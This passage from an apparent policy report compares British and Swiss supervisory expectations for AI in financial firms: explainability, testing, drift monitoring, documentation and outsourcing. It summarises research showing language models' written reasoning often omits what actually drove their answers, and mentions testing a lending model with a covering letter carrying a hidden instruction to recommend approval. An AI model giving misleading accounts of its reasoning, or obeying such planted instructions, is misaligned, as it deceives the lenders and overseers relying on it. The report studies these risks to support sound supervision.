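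Working out which variables drive a system's decisions is mainly a job for the firm's specialists. Jessica Rusu, then the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, drew on her earlier work in credit when she told the committee that a lender would need to understand and record which variables best predicted a decision. She was describing the firm's responsibility, which a data scientist would normally carry out. The manager needs the result in a form they can question. If a specialist reports that time at an address strongly affects refusals, the head of lending should ask how that affects people who rent.

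No regulator at the hearing asked managers to know how a model works internally. Geale said he would not expect the FCA's own supervisors to examine individual models, because they are not coders. The FCA could hardly blame a head of lending for not examining them either. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England thought it more important to understand when a model has changed, which he called one of the most difficult parts. This is primarily a job for specialists, but a manager has to know that a model can change and that somebody will report it.

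Hall seemed to set a higher standard. He said that nobody fully understands how these models work inside, but that understanding must be "almost full" where the risk is material. Taken literally, this would rule out large language models for any important task. But he also listed ways to manage the gap in understanding, including limits on the model, tests, checks for unexpected behaviour, comparison with a simpler version and a kill switch. He therefore seems to have counted knowing how a model behaves as understanding it. His committee monitors threats to the whole financial system and doesn't judge individual managers, so his remarks are weaker evidence of the SMCR standard than Geale's.

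Geale also said that the FCA had acted against a firm in the high-cost, short-term credit market that did not adequately understand its "black box" algorithm and produced poor outcomes. This supports his claim that ignorance is no excuse for the firm, but it doesn't establish how much an individual manager had to know. When asked about AI specifically, he said he was not aware of any case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management did not have a sufficient grasp of the technology.

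HCR Law asks whether a manager needs to know more than a tool's general premise and features. Under the FCA's existing guidance, they probably do. For example, a tool's premise might be that it reads bank statements and estimates what an applicant can afford. To control its risks, a manager would also need to know its weaknesses, such as misreading the irregular income of self-employed people.

### FINMA's approach to explainability

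FINMA also adjusts its expectations to how the system is used, but it starts with whom the institution must justify its decisions to. In Guidance 08/2024, it observed that institutions often could not understand, explain or reproduce the results of their AI applications, and so could not assess them critically. It examined explainability more closely where an institution had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, FINMA itself or the audit firm.

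For these applications, FINMA wanted institutions to understand the drivers "or the behaviour under different conditions", so that they could judge whether the results were plausible and robust. The second option matters for opaque models because it doesn't require an institution to know the mechanism. A bank that can't say exactly why its model rated a company as risky may still be able to show how the rating responds when sales fall by a tenth or debt doubles. In a footnote, FINMA added that the less an institution knows about how a complex and essential system works, the more important it is to check that the system fulfils its purpose.

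Evidence about how a system behaves can therefore make up for some missing knowledge, but it suits some of FINMA's five audiences better than others. An auditor may accept a hundred test results as proof that a credit model is sound, but the model's average behaviour doesn't explain to a client why they were refused a loan.

FINMA did not define when a decision has to be justified, which depends on other law, on contracts and on what the supervisor or auditor asks for. FINMA addressed its guidance to institutions rather than individuals, so the guidance doesn't specify what an executive must know personally. But executives have to decide whether a model is good enough to use, and they can't sensibly judge a lending model without knowing whether the bank will be able to give refused clients a reason.

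### How far explanations can be trusted

CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary, uses "explainability" to mean the ability to explain both how a system works and why it produced a result. Most tools sold to banks try to explain only the result, by estimating how much each input contributed to it, usually without examining the model's internal workings.

A common method uses Shapley values, which divide a model's result among its inputs. Suppose a lending model puts the risk of default at 4% for an applicant with low debt and a steady job, 8% for one with high debt, 6% for one who has just changed jobs and 20% for one with both problems. The last applicant's risk is 16 percentage points above the first's. If the method adds the debt first, debt contributes 4 points and the new job 12. If it adds the new job first, the job contributes 2 points and the debt 14. The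 method averages each input's contributions across the two orders, which gives 9 points to debt and 7 to the job.

The arithmetic is correct, but it can mislead the applicant. Told that the new job added 7 points, they might expect a risk of 13% once they have settled into it. The model would give 8%, because each problem adds more risk when the other is present. Another method could measure how much the risk falls when each problem is removed. It would report 12 points for the job and 14 for the debt, which add up to more than the whole difference, and neither method gives the single true explanation.

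*Managing explanations*, by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), examines such problems for the Financial Stability Institute, a body at the Bank for International Settlements that helps financial supervisors. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists the limitations they found. An explanation may not match how the model made its decision, and a small change in the data can produce a very different one. An explanation that fits some cases may not hold for a wider population, and there is no agreed correct explanation to check it against. *Managing explanations* concludes that full explainability could be hard to achieve for models in which huge numbers of parameters interact.

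Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest that model risk rules could let supervisors accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the institution assesses its risks properly and adds safeguards. They would be stricter about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. For these, supervisors might restrict complex AI to certain kinds of exposure or set a minimum for the results. The proposal is close to FINMA's approach, although it is non-binding advice to supervisors.

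Language models raise a further difficulty because they can write their own explanations, which usually sound convincing. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested such explanations in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint had evidently changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

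A second Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), compared a model's account of itself with its internal calculations. The researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, the model's answer gave the school method of carrying the 1. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

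Newer models have replaced all three, and neither experiment used credit files, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a bank's present tools behave. The problem is still serious for a lender, because a model could lower a company's rating because of the director's name and give weak cash flow as the reason. If cash flow is a little weak, nobody reading that file alone would notice that the name had affected the rating.

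### What firms say about their own understanding

In the Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, 46% of firms using AI said they understood it only partially, and 34% said they understood it completely. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported the 46% in its opening sentence as "nearly half" of users. Mutton correctly quoted 34% at the start of the hearing as the share of firms that fully understood their models, but later gave it as the share that did not.

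The survey asked firms, not senior managers, so it is unclear whose knowledge the answers describe. A bank whose data scientists understand a model thoroughly might report complete understanding even if the head of lending does not know the model's limits. Firms may also have meant different things by "understanding", as Innovate Finance and Geale do. A specialist who takes the word to mean knowing how a model works internally should answer "partial" for any language model, so some of the 46% who gave that answer may have been more honest or better informed than the 34% who reported complete understanding. The figures also predate the spread of AI agents.

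Mutton found some reassurance in how firms used AI. He said they rated roughly 70% of their applications as low-impact, and gave customer identity checks and anti-money-laundering work as examples. FINMA would probably disagree about the examples, since it considers AI generally riskier when institutions use it to comply with supervisory law. If the required level of understanding depends on the risk, a firm that underestimates an application's risk will also require too little understanding from the manager responsible for it.

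### Whether the standard deters useful AI

A senior manager who approves an AI tool risks being fined and losing their career, while most of the benefit goes to customers and shareholders. If the manager also can't tell how well they must understand the tool, refusing it may be the safer choice for them, even when customers would be better off with it. HCR Law warns that uncertainty could have this chilling effect.

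The support for this claim is mostly opinion. One submission cited for it came from TRAIS (2025), a research project in which British and Indian lawyers and technologists build AI models to satisfy hypothetical financial regulations. The team may understand the rules well, but its submission is not a lender's account of abandoning a good tool because an executive feared a penalty.

Other evidence points the other way. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that industry respondents did not see the current frameworks as blocking safe adoption, although they asked for practical guidance. In the 2024 survey, firms named data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI. Rusu also described firms that were reluctant to adopt new technology of any kind, a reluctance that fear of liability for AI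 can't fully explain.

Geale attributed the industry's caution to the SMCR, because "the buck stops with an individual." The FCA therefore accepts that personal accountability slows firms down, but regards this as a benefit. Whether it is a benefit depends on which tools firms hold back. Rusu said that the FCA had seen many compelling examples of AI giving customers better outcomes in credit decisions, so excessive caution there can deny customers those outcomes. To separate harmful deterrence from sensible caution, researchers would need cases in which a tool had performed well in tests and a firm had dropped it because of personal liability, rather than cost or poor data. Without such cases, the claim that accountability deters firms from using beneficial tools is plausible but unproven. The request for clearer guidance doesn't depend on that claim, since managers may need to know the standard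 even if it doesn't deter them.

### A scorecard and a language model

A traditional scorecard makes the standard easy to meet. Suppose a bank scores personal loan applicants on 12 inputs, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, adds up the points and lends to anyone with at least 600. An applicant scores 580 after losing 35 points for a missed payment. Without the missed payment, they would have scored 615 and got the loan. The bank can confidently give the missed payment as its reason for refusing the loan, because the decision depends only on the total points.

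The head of lending should know which inputs matter most in this scorecard, as well as its purpose. The table of points fits on one page, so there is little excuse for not knowing them. The manager should also know the scorecard's limits. If it was built from the records of past borrowers, the bank has little evidence about the kinds of people it used to refuse, and someone who has recently moved to Britain may score badly only because they have no credit history there.

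The scorecard is simple because each of its 12 inputs affects the score separately. A machine-learning model could use the same 12 but let the effect of one depend on others, as with debt and the new job in the earlier example. Twelve inputs form 66 pairs, and the model may also combine three or more. Specialists would then have to estimate which inputs led to a refusal, and the head of lending should ask how stable those estimates are before the bank puts them in refusal letters.

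Suppose the bank also uses a large language model to draft credit assessments for small businesses. The model reads a company's accounts, bank statements and covering letter, then writes a four-page assessment and recommends a rating. A credit officer makes the decision. Nobody at the bank knows how the model produces its assessments, and the supplier only partly knows.

The head of business lending can still know the main ways the model fails. It may misstate a figure, overlook a debt mentioned in a footnote or adopt the optimistic tone of the company's letter. The manager needs to know how often these failures happen and whether credit officers catch them, but doesn't need to know why they happen.

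Specialists can look for what drives a rating by changing one fact at a time. They might take 200 old files, replace only the director's name and find that the recommended rating changes in 14 of them. Because a language model can give different answers to the same file, they also need to rerun the original files unchanged. If the rating changes in 12 of the 200 reruns, the name may have had little or no effect. If it changes in only one, the bank has a problem, even if the written assessments sound reasonable.

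When the bank refuses a loan, the credit officer should rely on facts they have checked in the accounts and give the company those reasons, rather than copy the model's draft. The bank can then justify the decision even though it can't fully explain the draft. This works only if the officer forms their own view, since a persuasive draft can convince them before they open the accounts.

If the bank later removes the credit officer to save time, the reasons the model gives become the bank's reasons, and nobody can confirm that they are what led to the decision. The head of business lending could reasonably have approved the model for drafting while knowing only its purpose, limits and failure modes. If the manager knew no more than that, letting the model refuse companies on its own would be much harder to defend.

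## Documentation, testing and independent review

A senior manager who approves a model without knowing its internal workings relies on evidence that others have gathered. Staff have to list the model, check its data, test it and record the results, which someone outside the development team must examine. FINMA devotes most of Guidance 08/2024 to this work. The closest British counterpart is the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023).

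FINMA observed that Swiss institutions focused on data protection and paid less attention to whether their models were correct, stable and free of bias. A bank with those priorities may not know how often its lending model misreads applicants' payslips.

### Listing the applications and ranking their risks

Some institutions defined AI narrowly to focus on the risks they considered larger or newer. FINMA assessed whether their definitions were broad enough, because older applications can present similar risks and institutions must address the same risks in the same way. For example, a 2012 scorecard for deciding mortgage applications can do more harm than a new chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. FINMA points to the OECD's definition, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The commentary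 on cdbf.ch notes that deciding what counts as AI is difficult without a Swiss AI statute, and suggests drawing on the European Union's AI Act.

Institutions also struggled to keep their inventories complete, because many departments develop or use AI and anyone can open a generative tool. For example, a claims handler might paste a medical report into a public chatbot that appears in no project plan. FINMA assessed whether institutions had a complete inventory and, where they had many or significant applications, whether they managed it centrally. The average respondent to FINMA's survey had only a handful of applications in use, so many inventories would be short, provided that institutions knew about everything their staff were using.

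Not every institution had consistent criteria for picking out the applications that needed special attention. FINMA leaves the criteria to the institutions but lists factors they might consider:

| What the institution estimates | Factors on FINMA's list |
|---|---|
| Materiality: how much a failure would matter | Importance for compliance with financial market law; financial effect on the institution; legal and reputational risks; importance of the product to the institution and its clients; number and type of clients affected; consequences of errors or failure |
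| Likelihood: how probable it is that the risks materialise | Complexity, including how explainable and predictable the application is; type and amount of data; unsuitable development or monitoring processes; autonomy and integration into other processes; frequent recalibration; links between models; exposure to attacks or failures, which outsourcing can increase |

FINMA generally considers AI riskier where it performs critical functions, strongly affects clients or employees, or is used in regulatory compliance. It does not regard AI as high-risk in itself.

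FINMA gives no formula for combining materiality and likelihood, and a simple one can produce misleading results. Suppose a bank scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores. A stable model that could wrongly freeze thousands of accounts might get 5 for materiality and 1 for likelihood. A tool that often garbles the minutes of internal meetings might get 1 for materiality and 5 for likelihood. Both end up with 5 points, although the bank urgently needs a fallback for the account model and can rely on readers to catch errors in the minutes. Recording the two scores separately avoids this problem.

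### Data quality

According to FINMA, data quality often matters more than the choice of model, because AI applications often learn from data automatically. Some institutions nevertheless had no requirements or controls for data quality. FINMA assessed whether internal rules ensured the completeness, correctness, integrity and availability of data and secured access to it.

Data can pass all these checks and still be unsuitable. The Swiss National Bank kept its policy rate below zero from early 2015 to September 2022. A mortgage model trained only on data from those years has few examples of how borrowers cope with rising rates, even if every record is accurate. FINMA warns that historical data may stop being representative when the environment changes, and that it may carry an old bias into new forecasts. If loan officers used to refuse single mothers too often, a model trained on their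 decisions will tend to do the same.

Data quality is harder to judge in text and images. Software can detect a missing income figure because the field is empty, but a photograph that leaves out the worst dent in a car still looks complete. An institution that buys a system may not know the underlying data at all, and cdbf.ch describes FINMA's expectation as demanding in that case.

### Tests before and after launch

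FINMA found weaknesses in how some institutions chose their performance indicators and tests, and in how they monitored applications afterwards. It assessed whether institutions scheduled tests of accuracy, robustness, stability and, where necessary, bias. It also assessed whether they chose performance indicators in advance and whether specialists from the business supplied test questions with expected answers.

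Choosing the indicator in advance prevents developers from picking a flattering one after they have seen the results. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 payments are fraudulent. A fraud model that never flags anything would be right 99.8% of the time, but it would score zero if the bank had decided beforehand to measure the share of frauds caught.

FINMA names several kinds of test, including backtesting and out-of-sample testing. In backtesting, staff compare a model's past predictions with what happened. If a lending model predicted that 3% of the borrowers of 2024 would default and 5% did, it underestimated defaults. Out-of-sample testing gives a result sooner. Developers set aside perhaps a fifth of the old loan files while they build the model, then check how well it predicts the outcomes in those files. If a model does well on the files used to build it but badly on the others, it has fitted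 chance patterns in the first set, which is called overfitting.

In a sensitivity analysis, staff change an input slightly and see how much the result changes. If a drop of 100 francs in monthly income raises an applicant's estimated risk from 4% to 9%, the model is too unstable to rely on near the cut-off. In a stress test, they run the model under extreme conditions, such as a doubling of unemployment. In adversarial testing, they feed it false or deceptive input, such as a forged payslip or, for a language model, a covering letter with a hidden instruction to recommend approval.

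Staff can also run a simpler model on the same cases. If a scorecard with 12 inputs ranks applicants almost as well as a model with 2,000, the bank gains little from the added complexity. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for banks, also says that a traditional technique may be more suitable where AI improves performance only slightly.

Each test can miss problems. A bank can backtest a lending model only on people who received a loan, because it never learns whether the others would have repaid. The PRA warned that an out-of-sample test may miss a problem if the files set aside come from the same unrepresentative sample as the rest. For example, if a bank's past borrowers all applied at a branch, testing the model on a fifth of their files could produce excellent results without showing how it would perform on applicants from a price comparison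 website. The PRA also noted that firms often test models on clean data and then use them on messy data, so the results overstate how well the models will work for customers.

For the period after launch, FINMA assessed whether institutions had ways to check that outputs remained correct, such as thresholds, sampling or a fixed set of test cases. It also assessed whether they monitored for data drift, a change in the input data that can make a model no longer suitable, and whether they had planned how to recognise and handle exceptions.

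### When staff overrule the model

Staff corrections, which FINMA treats as part of monitoring, can reveal a weakness that the tests missed, especially if the bank sorts them by type of applicant. Suppose credit officers review 1,000 of a model's recommendations in a quarter, 100 of them for self-employed applicants. They change 60 recommendations, and 45 of those are for the self-employed. The officers have therefore overruled the model in 45% of self-employed cases and in fewer than 2% of the others, a difference hidden by the overall rate of 6%. On reading the files, the bank might discover that the model counts a month without an invoice as a month without work.

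The officers could also be wrong. They may distrust the model out of habit or have prejudices of their own. If they granted loans that the model would have refused, the bank can later check how many of those borrowers repaid. It can't do this for applicants they refused against the model's advice, so it needs the officers' reasons.

None of this is possible unless the system keeps the original recommendation, rather than overwriting it, and records the officer's decision and the reason for the change.

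### What the file should contain

Some institutions had no central documentation requirements, and some existing documents were too vague or did not suit their readers. For material applications, FINMA assessed whether the documentation covered the subjects below. The entries on the right are for an imaginary lending model.

| Subject | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides on personal loans of up to 50,000 francs; not for businesses |
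| Selection and preparation of data | 80,000 loans from 2016 to 2024, with their sources, the records left out and the results of quality checks |
| Choice of model | Why the bank preferred this model to its old scorecard |
| Performance measures | Share of all defaults that occur among the tenth of borrowers with the worst scores |
| Assumptions | Applicants declare all their debts |
| Limitations | Unreliable for people with less than a year of credit history in Switzerland |
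| Tests and controls | Results and dates, the version tested, and the cases that go to an employee |
| Fallback | The old scorecard, with the names of those who can switch to it |

FINMA looked in particular detail at the data, including whether the file described checks for integrity, correctness, appropriateness, relevance, bias and stability. The data for the mortgage model trained only on years of negative rates would be correct but not relevant. FINMA also considered how the institution ensured that the application was robust, reliable and traceable, and whether the institution had justified and reviewed the risk category.

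Different readers need different versions of the documentation. The commentary on cdbf.ch mentions advisers, secretaries and compliance officers. An adviser who speaks to applicants needs to know that the model is unreliable for recent arrivals, but not how the developers prepared the data. Executives most need the entry on limitations, but developers have the least incentive to write it well because they want their model approved. Unlike "Performance may vary", an entry such as "Misjudged 30 of the 200 self-employed applicants in the test" gives the executive information they can use to make a decision.

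### Independent review

FINMA did not always find a clear separation between the people who developed an application and those who reviewed it. Only a few institutions had qualified staff independently review the entire development process. For material applications, FINMA assessed whether reviewers gave an objective, informed and unbiased opinion on how appropriate and reliable the process was for its use, and whether developers took account of their findings.

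A review of the finished model alone can miss a serious flaw. If developers build 40 versions of a lending model, try them all on the same test files and keep the one that scores best, some of its lead will be luck. A reviewer can't detect this from the winning result alone, but can ask for a new test on fresh files if the record shows all 40 attempts.

FINMA did not specify how a small institution should find a reviewer who is both qualified and independent. If a private bank's only two data scientists built the model together, the bank has no suitable reviewer on staff and may have to pay an outside specialist. The bank does not need an independent review of every tool, because FINMA takes an institution's size and complexity into account and directed its questions about independent review at material applications.

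### The PRA's principles for banks

SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to British-incorporated banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if the PRA allows them to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, the funds they must have to absorb losses. It does not apply to banks that use standard formulas instead, though the PRA considers that they may find the principles useful. SS1/23 also excludes credit unions, insurers and the British branches of foreign banks.

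Whether SS1/23 covers a bank therefore depends on whether the bank has permission to use its own capital models, not on its use of AI. An online bank that lets AI decide every loan is outside SS1/23 if it uses the standard capital formulas. A large bank with permission to use its own capital models must apply the principles to all its models, including those it buys and those unrelated to capital. SS1/23 does not cover insurers, so a British insurer with an AI claims model needs other guidance, such as the FCA's October 2026 examples of good and poor practice.

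The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into output. Both input and output may be qualitative, so a language model that reads company accounts and drafts a credit assessment appears to qualify. A bank's model inventory must also cover models under development and retired ones. It should compare each model's intended use with its actual use, because banks tend to extend models to new uses. A model approved for choosing which customers to telephone may later be used to decide whose credit limit to cut. The bank gives each model a tier based on its materiality and complexity, and someone independent reassesses the tier.

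The board decides how much model risk the bank will accept, including thresholds for performance and a tolerance for errors. It receives regular reports, and the PRA expects it to challenge the results of the most material models. One or more senior managers must have overall responsibility for the model risk management framework, and their statements of responsibilities must record this. The PRA wants this role to go to the most senior person responsible for the risks from the bank's models, so the chief risk officer is a natural choice. That person's duties may include ensuring that validation is independent, finding enough staff and acting promptly when model risk exceeds the board's limit.

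A senior manager owns the framework, and each model has its own owner, who is accountable for its development, implementation and use. A model's users must respect its purpose and known limitations. The bank assesses itself against the principles at least once a year, and the senior manager must make sure that plans exist to close any gaps. The PRA doesn't collect these assessments routinely but can ask for them.

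Banks should test models against past results from varied economic conditions and against plausible future scenarios. Where practicable, they should also compare each model with a "challenger", an alternative model for the same task. If a model recalibrates itself, the bank should test it again once small changes add up to a material one. The documentation should be detailed enough for an outside expert to understand the model and replicate its results.

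Independent validators need reporting lines separate from those of developers and model owners, enough standing to be heard, and access to the board or its committees. Before the bank uses a model, they examine its theory, data and results. They also share responsibility for checking that the bank's software runs the model as intended, and they revalidate the model periodically.

**Mitigants** are the measures a bank takes when a model underperforms. In a post-model adjustment, staff correct the model's results, for example by adding two percentage points to the estimated risk of every restaurant during a downturn. The bank should show decision-makers the results with and without the adjustment. If staff keep making the same correction, the bank should consider whether the model has a design flaw. The bank can also restrict what the model does. For material models, it needs rules on when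 people may use a model outside its approval or after a persistent breach of its limits, and on whom they must tell.

### What the Bank of England has added

The Bank has since published observations, industry views and a statement of its plans. These documents indicate how supervisors may apply SS1/23 to AI, but they do not amend it.

The PRA presented its slides to the chief risk officers of 21 firms in October 2025 (PRA, 2025). Shortly afterwards, the Bank of England asked banks and insurers about obstacles to adopting AI. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (February 2026) reports that several participants found SS1/23 pragmatic and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Several also said that traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative tools and agents spread, because it emphasises understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing,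 monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

Firms naturally prefer a standard they can meet, but the PRA has given them some support. In its slides, it warns that popular explanation tools are likely to mislead about which inputs matter, because they assume that inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. A validator who approved a model based on such a tool's ranking of inputs might have learned little about the model.

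On 1 April 2026 the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the PRA's principles deliberately included factors relevant to AI. The Bank promised the Treasury Committee additions, which would draw on the good practice it had seen in supervision and other discussions with firms.

The most specific ideas come from the AI Consortium, a forum of firms and other experts run jointly by the Bank of England and the FCA. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), published in August, record members' views, not official policy. Members said that firms often classify generative AI as high-risk under SS1/23, which makes it hard to apply lighter controls to harmless uses. They suggested that the classification should take account of mitigating factors backed by strong governance and clear boundaries. One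 member questioned whether complexity alone should determine the classification, since firms have long experience with complex models and the new difficulty is unpredictable output.

Members also proposed testing a whole AI system as well as its parts. A bank's chatbot may combine a language model, written instructions and a search through product documents. If the supplier updates the language model in March, the bank's February test no longer covers the version customers are using, even though the other parts are unchanged.

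### Where the two approaches differ

FINMA and the PRA agree on most of what firms should do. Both look for a complete inventory, closer control of riskier models, suitable data, testing, monitoring, independent review and a plan in case a model fails. Both also treat staff corrections as evidence.

The PRA asks more of the banks it covers than FINMA does. They must have a senior manager who owns the model risk framework, a board that sets limits on model risk, and validators who report to different people from the developers. FINMA assessed whether responsibilities were defined but did not specify a senior manager for the framework. It looked for independent review of material applications, while the PRA expects every model to be reviewed, in a depth that depends on the model's tier. A British bank's documentation must also let an expert replicate the model's results, and FINMA set no comparable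 standard.

FINMA's guidance applies more widely than the PRA's SS1/23, covering insurers, fund managers and small banks, although FINMA scales its expectations to their size and risks. FINMA also looked for broad staff training and paid special attention to decisions that institutions have to explain to clients. It names adversarial tests, which SS1/23 does not mention. A large bank active in both countries could use the PRA's framework as its common standard, but would have to add these points in Switzerland.

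### A monitoring example

Neither regulator prescribes how to measure drift, though the PRA expects thresholds for acceptable performance and FINMA assessed whether institutions monitored changes in input data. Lenders often use the population stability index, which compares the current spread of applicants across score bands with the spread when the model was approved.

Suppose a bank divides applicants for personal loans into four bands by score, and each band held 25% of applicants when the bank approved the model. For each band, an analyst subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. The index is the sum of the four results.

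| Score band | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 25% | 15% | −0.10 × ln(0.6) = 0.051 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln(0.8) = 0.011 |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln(1.2) = 0.009 |
| 4 (highest) | 25% | 35% | 0.10 × ln(1.4) = 0.034 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.105 |

A common rule of thumb treats 0.10 as a warning level and 0.25 as a major shift, so a result of 0.105 is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that anything is wrong. The index would be the same if the shares were reversed and most applicants had moved into the lower bands.

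If the bank lends to everyone in bands 3 and 4, it now approves 65% of applicants instead of 50%. This may be harmless, because a new advertising campaign could have attracted people with better finances. It would be worrying if the company supplying income data had started to report bonuses as regular salary, which would raise scores.

With 2,000 applicants a month, the bank makes 1,300 loans instead of 1,000. Assume that, at approval, 12% of people in band 1 would default, 6% in band 2, 3% in band 3 and 1% in band 4. If the applicants really are better, the bank should expect 25 defaults from a month's loans, or 1.9%. If the income data is wrong and 300 people who belong in band 2 have crossed the cut-off, it should expect 38, or 2.9%. Backtesting would reveal the difference only once borrowers had had time to miss payments, perhaps a year later. If the data is wrong, the bank would by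 then have made 3,600 loans that it meant to refuse. An analyst could find the cause in a day or two by comparing 50 recent payslips with the incomes in the system.

The monitoring record should contain the date, the model version, the number of applicants, the shares in each band, the index and the bank's threshold. It should also name the person who investigated, describe what they checked and found, and state who decided how to respond and when the bank will check again. The number of applicants matters because the shares fluctuate more by chance in small samples. With four bands and only 30 applicants, chance alone would produce an index of roughly 0.10 on average. With 2,000 applicants, it would produce less than 0.01.

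The model owner's team investigates a rise in scores first, because it knows about the advertising and the data supplier. The PRA expects an independent review of monitoring reports (SS1/23), so a validator should then check the calculation and the explanation. If the team attributes the rise to the advertising campaign, the validator can check whether scores also rose among applicants who came through other channels. FINMA doesn't assign these tasks, but a Swiss bank could divide them the same way.

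A useful report to the head of lending would leave out the logarithms and be short: approvals have risen from 50% to 65% of applicants, the income data is wrong, the bank expects about 13 more defaults a month than the model predicts, and the team recommends sending applicants near the cut-off to an employee until the supplier corrects the data. The head of lending then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the bank records the decision. The senior manager responsible for the framework should hear that a threshold was crossed and whether staff followed the procedure. If the change in performance is significant, the board's regular report should include the case. In Switzerland, the report would go to the executive whom the bank has made responsible for lending.

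The bank should always compare the current shares with those at approval. If the same shift had happened in ten equal monthly steps and the analyst had compared each month only with the previous one, the index would have been about 0.001 each time. The PRA's slides recommend tracking the total of small changes for the same reason. A threshold is also only a prompt to investigate. With shares of 16, 20, 30 and 34%, the index would be about 0.088 and trigger no warning, although the bank would be approving 64% of applicants.

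### Paperwork without control

A bank could have every document described here, including a full model inventory, a policy signed by the board and a validator's report, and still not control its models. It might not notice, for example, if its lending model began refusing applicants it should accept.

The PRA has seen signs of this. In some cases a firm's policy rated every AI model as at least medium complexity, but its inventory listed AI models as low. Firms often said that how often they monitored a model depended on its tier, but their policies mostly set no numerical limits. The PRA concluded that firms were not monitoring AI models often enough. For example, it said that checks every six months may be too infrequent for a model that recalibrates itself. SS1/23 had by then been in effect for 17 months.

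At a discussion hosted by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) in the same month, senior model risk managers from ten banks and building societies agreed that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how their firms categorised, listed, monitored and validated models. A consultancy has an interest in finding problems it can help to solve, but these gaps largely match what the PRA saw as a supervisor.

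Paperwork may also slow the adoption of AI. In the February summary, the Bank of England reported that cautious risk departments may be delaying AI projects, partly because they want to demonstrate compliance comprehensively. Participants disagreed about whether these departments were too cautious.

The PRA could spot the false complexity ratings only because the firms had written down both the policy and the ratings. Without an inventory, the models would have escaped closer checks and nobody could have shown why. The firms failed to compare the ratings with the policy themselves, a job that SS1/23 gives to validators and internal auditors.

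As its main remedy, the PRA suggests clear, measurable triggers for revalidating a model, linked to the amount of risk the board has accepted. Because an AI model can deteriorate too suddenly to be repaired in time, the PRA also suggests approving a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, having a kill switch. In the lending example, the policy could set rules that an auditor can check, such as requiring staff to find the cause within ten working days if the index exceeds 0.10 and to return to the old scorecard if it exceeds 0.25.

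Members of the AI Consortium proposed a similar procedure for new kinds of system. The firm identifies the type of failure, detects it from observable signals, decides the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and applies controls it chose in advance. For the lending model, the firm would identify wrong income data as the failure, detect it from a rise in the index, diagnose it from a sample of payslips, and send borderline cases to an employee.

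A bank can test such a fallback plan by rehearsing it. It could run one day's applications through the old scorecard and count how many decisions it produces on time. The rehearsal might reveal that the documented fallback no longer works because somebody disconnected the scorecard's data two years ago.

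## AI that the firm buys or outsources

Financial firms buy much of their most important AI from other companies. In the Bank of England and FCA survey of October 2026, third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% two years earlier, according to DIGIT. Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, those whose failure would matter most to them, the share rose from 35% to 53%. Part of the rise may reflect the change in respondents.

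A senior manager can't hand responsibility to a supplier, a colleague or a model. But buying a system changes what the manager can find out about it, because the supplier holds the training data, the test results and often the model itself. It also changes which rules apply.

### Buying, outsourcing and the supplier's own suppliers

An insurer that wants to estimate repair costs from photographs of damaged cars can buy software and run it on its own computers. It can also outsource the work, which means having another company perform a function the insurer would otherwise perform itself. Either way, the insurer may depend on companies with which it has no contract, such as the developer of an image model that the supplier has built into its product.

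The main Swiss text is FINMA's circular 2018/3 on outsourcing. In Britain, the FCA's rules are in chapter 8 of the systems and controls part of its Handbook (SYSC 8), and the PRA sets out its expectations in supervisory statement SS2/21.

| Arrangement | Switzerland | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The firm buys software and runs it | Usually outside circular 2018/3; the general duties on organisation and risk management apply | Not normally outsourcing under SYSC 8; SS2/21 still expects controls that match the risk |
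| Another company performs the function | Circular 2018/3, if the function is significant | SYSC 8, which is strictest for critical or important functions; SS2/21 at firms the PRA supervises |
| The supplier relies on other companies | The institution must approve subcontractors that perform significant functions | SS2/21 expects the firm to assess important subcontractors and be able to object to them |

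AI that a firm uses over the internet is hard to place in this table. A bank that subscribes to a language model has arguably bought only access to software, but the supplier runs the model, receives the bank's data and can change the product overnight. British regulators have long treated many cloud services as outsourcing, so a bank needs a good reason to call such a subscription a simple purchase.

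A bank gains little with the PRA by arguing that it bought its lending model rather than outsourced it. SS2/21 gives off-the-shelf machine-learning models as an example of a purchase that is not normally outsourcing. But the PRA still expects firms to assess how material every third-party arrangement is, and to control a material purchase as firmly as comparable outsourcing.

Herrington Carmichael's *FCA Approach to AI* tells firms that rely on third-party AI to comply with SYSC 8 and with SYSC 15A, the FCA's chapter on operational resilience. That is sensible advice for a large bank, but it is broader than the law. A purchase may fall outside SYSC 8, and SYSC 15A doesn't cover core firms, such as most mortgage brokers.

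### What the outsourcing rules require

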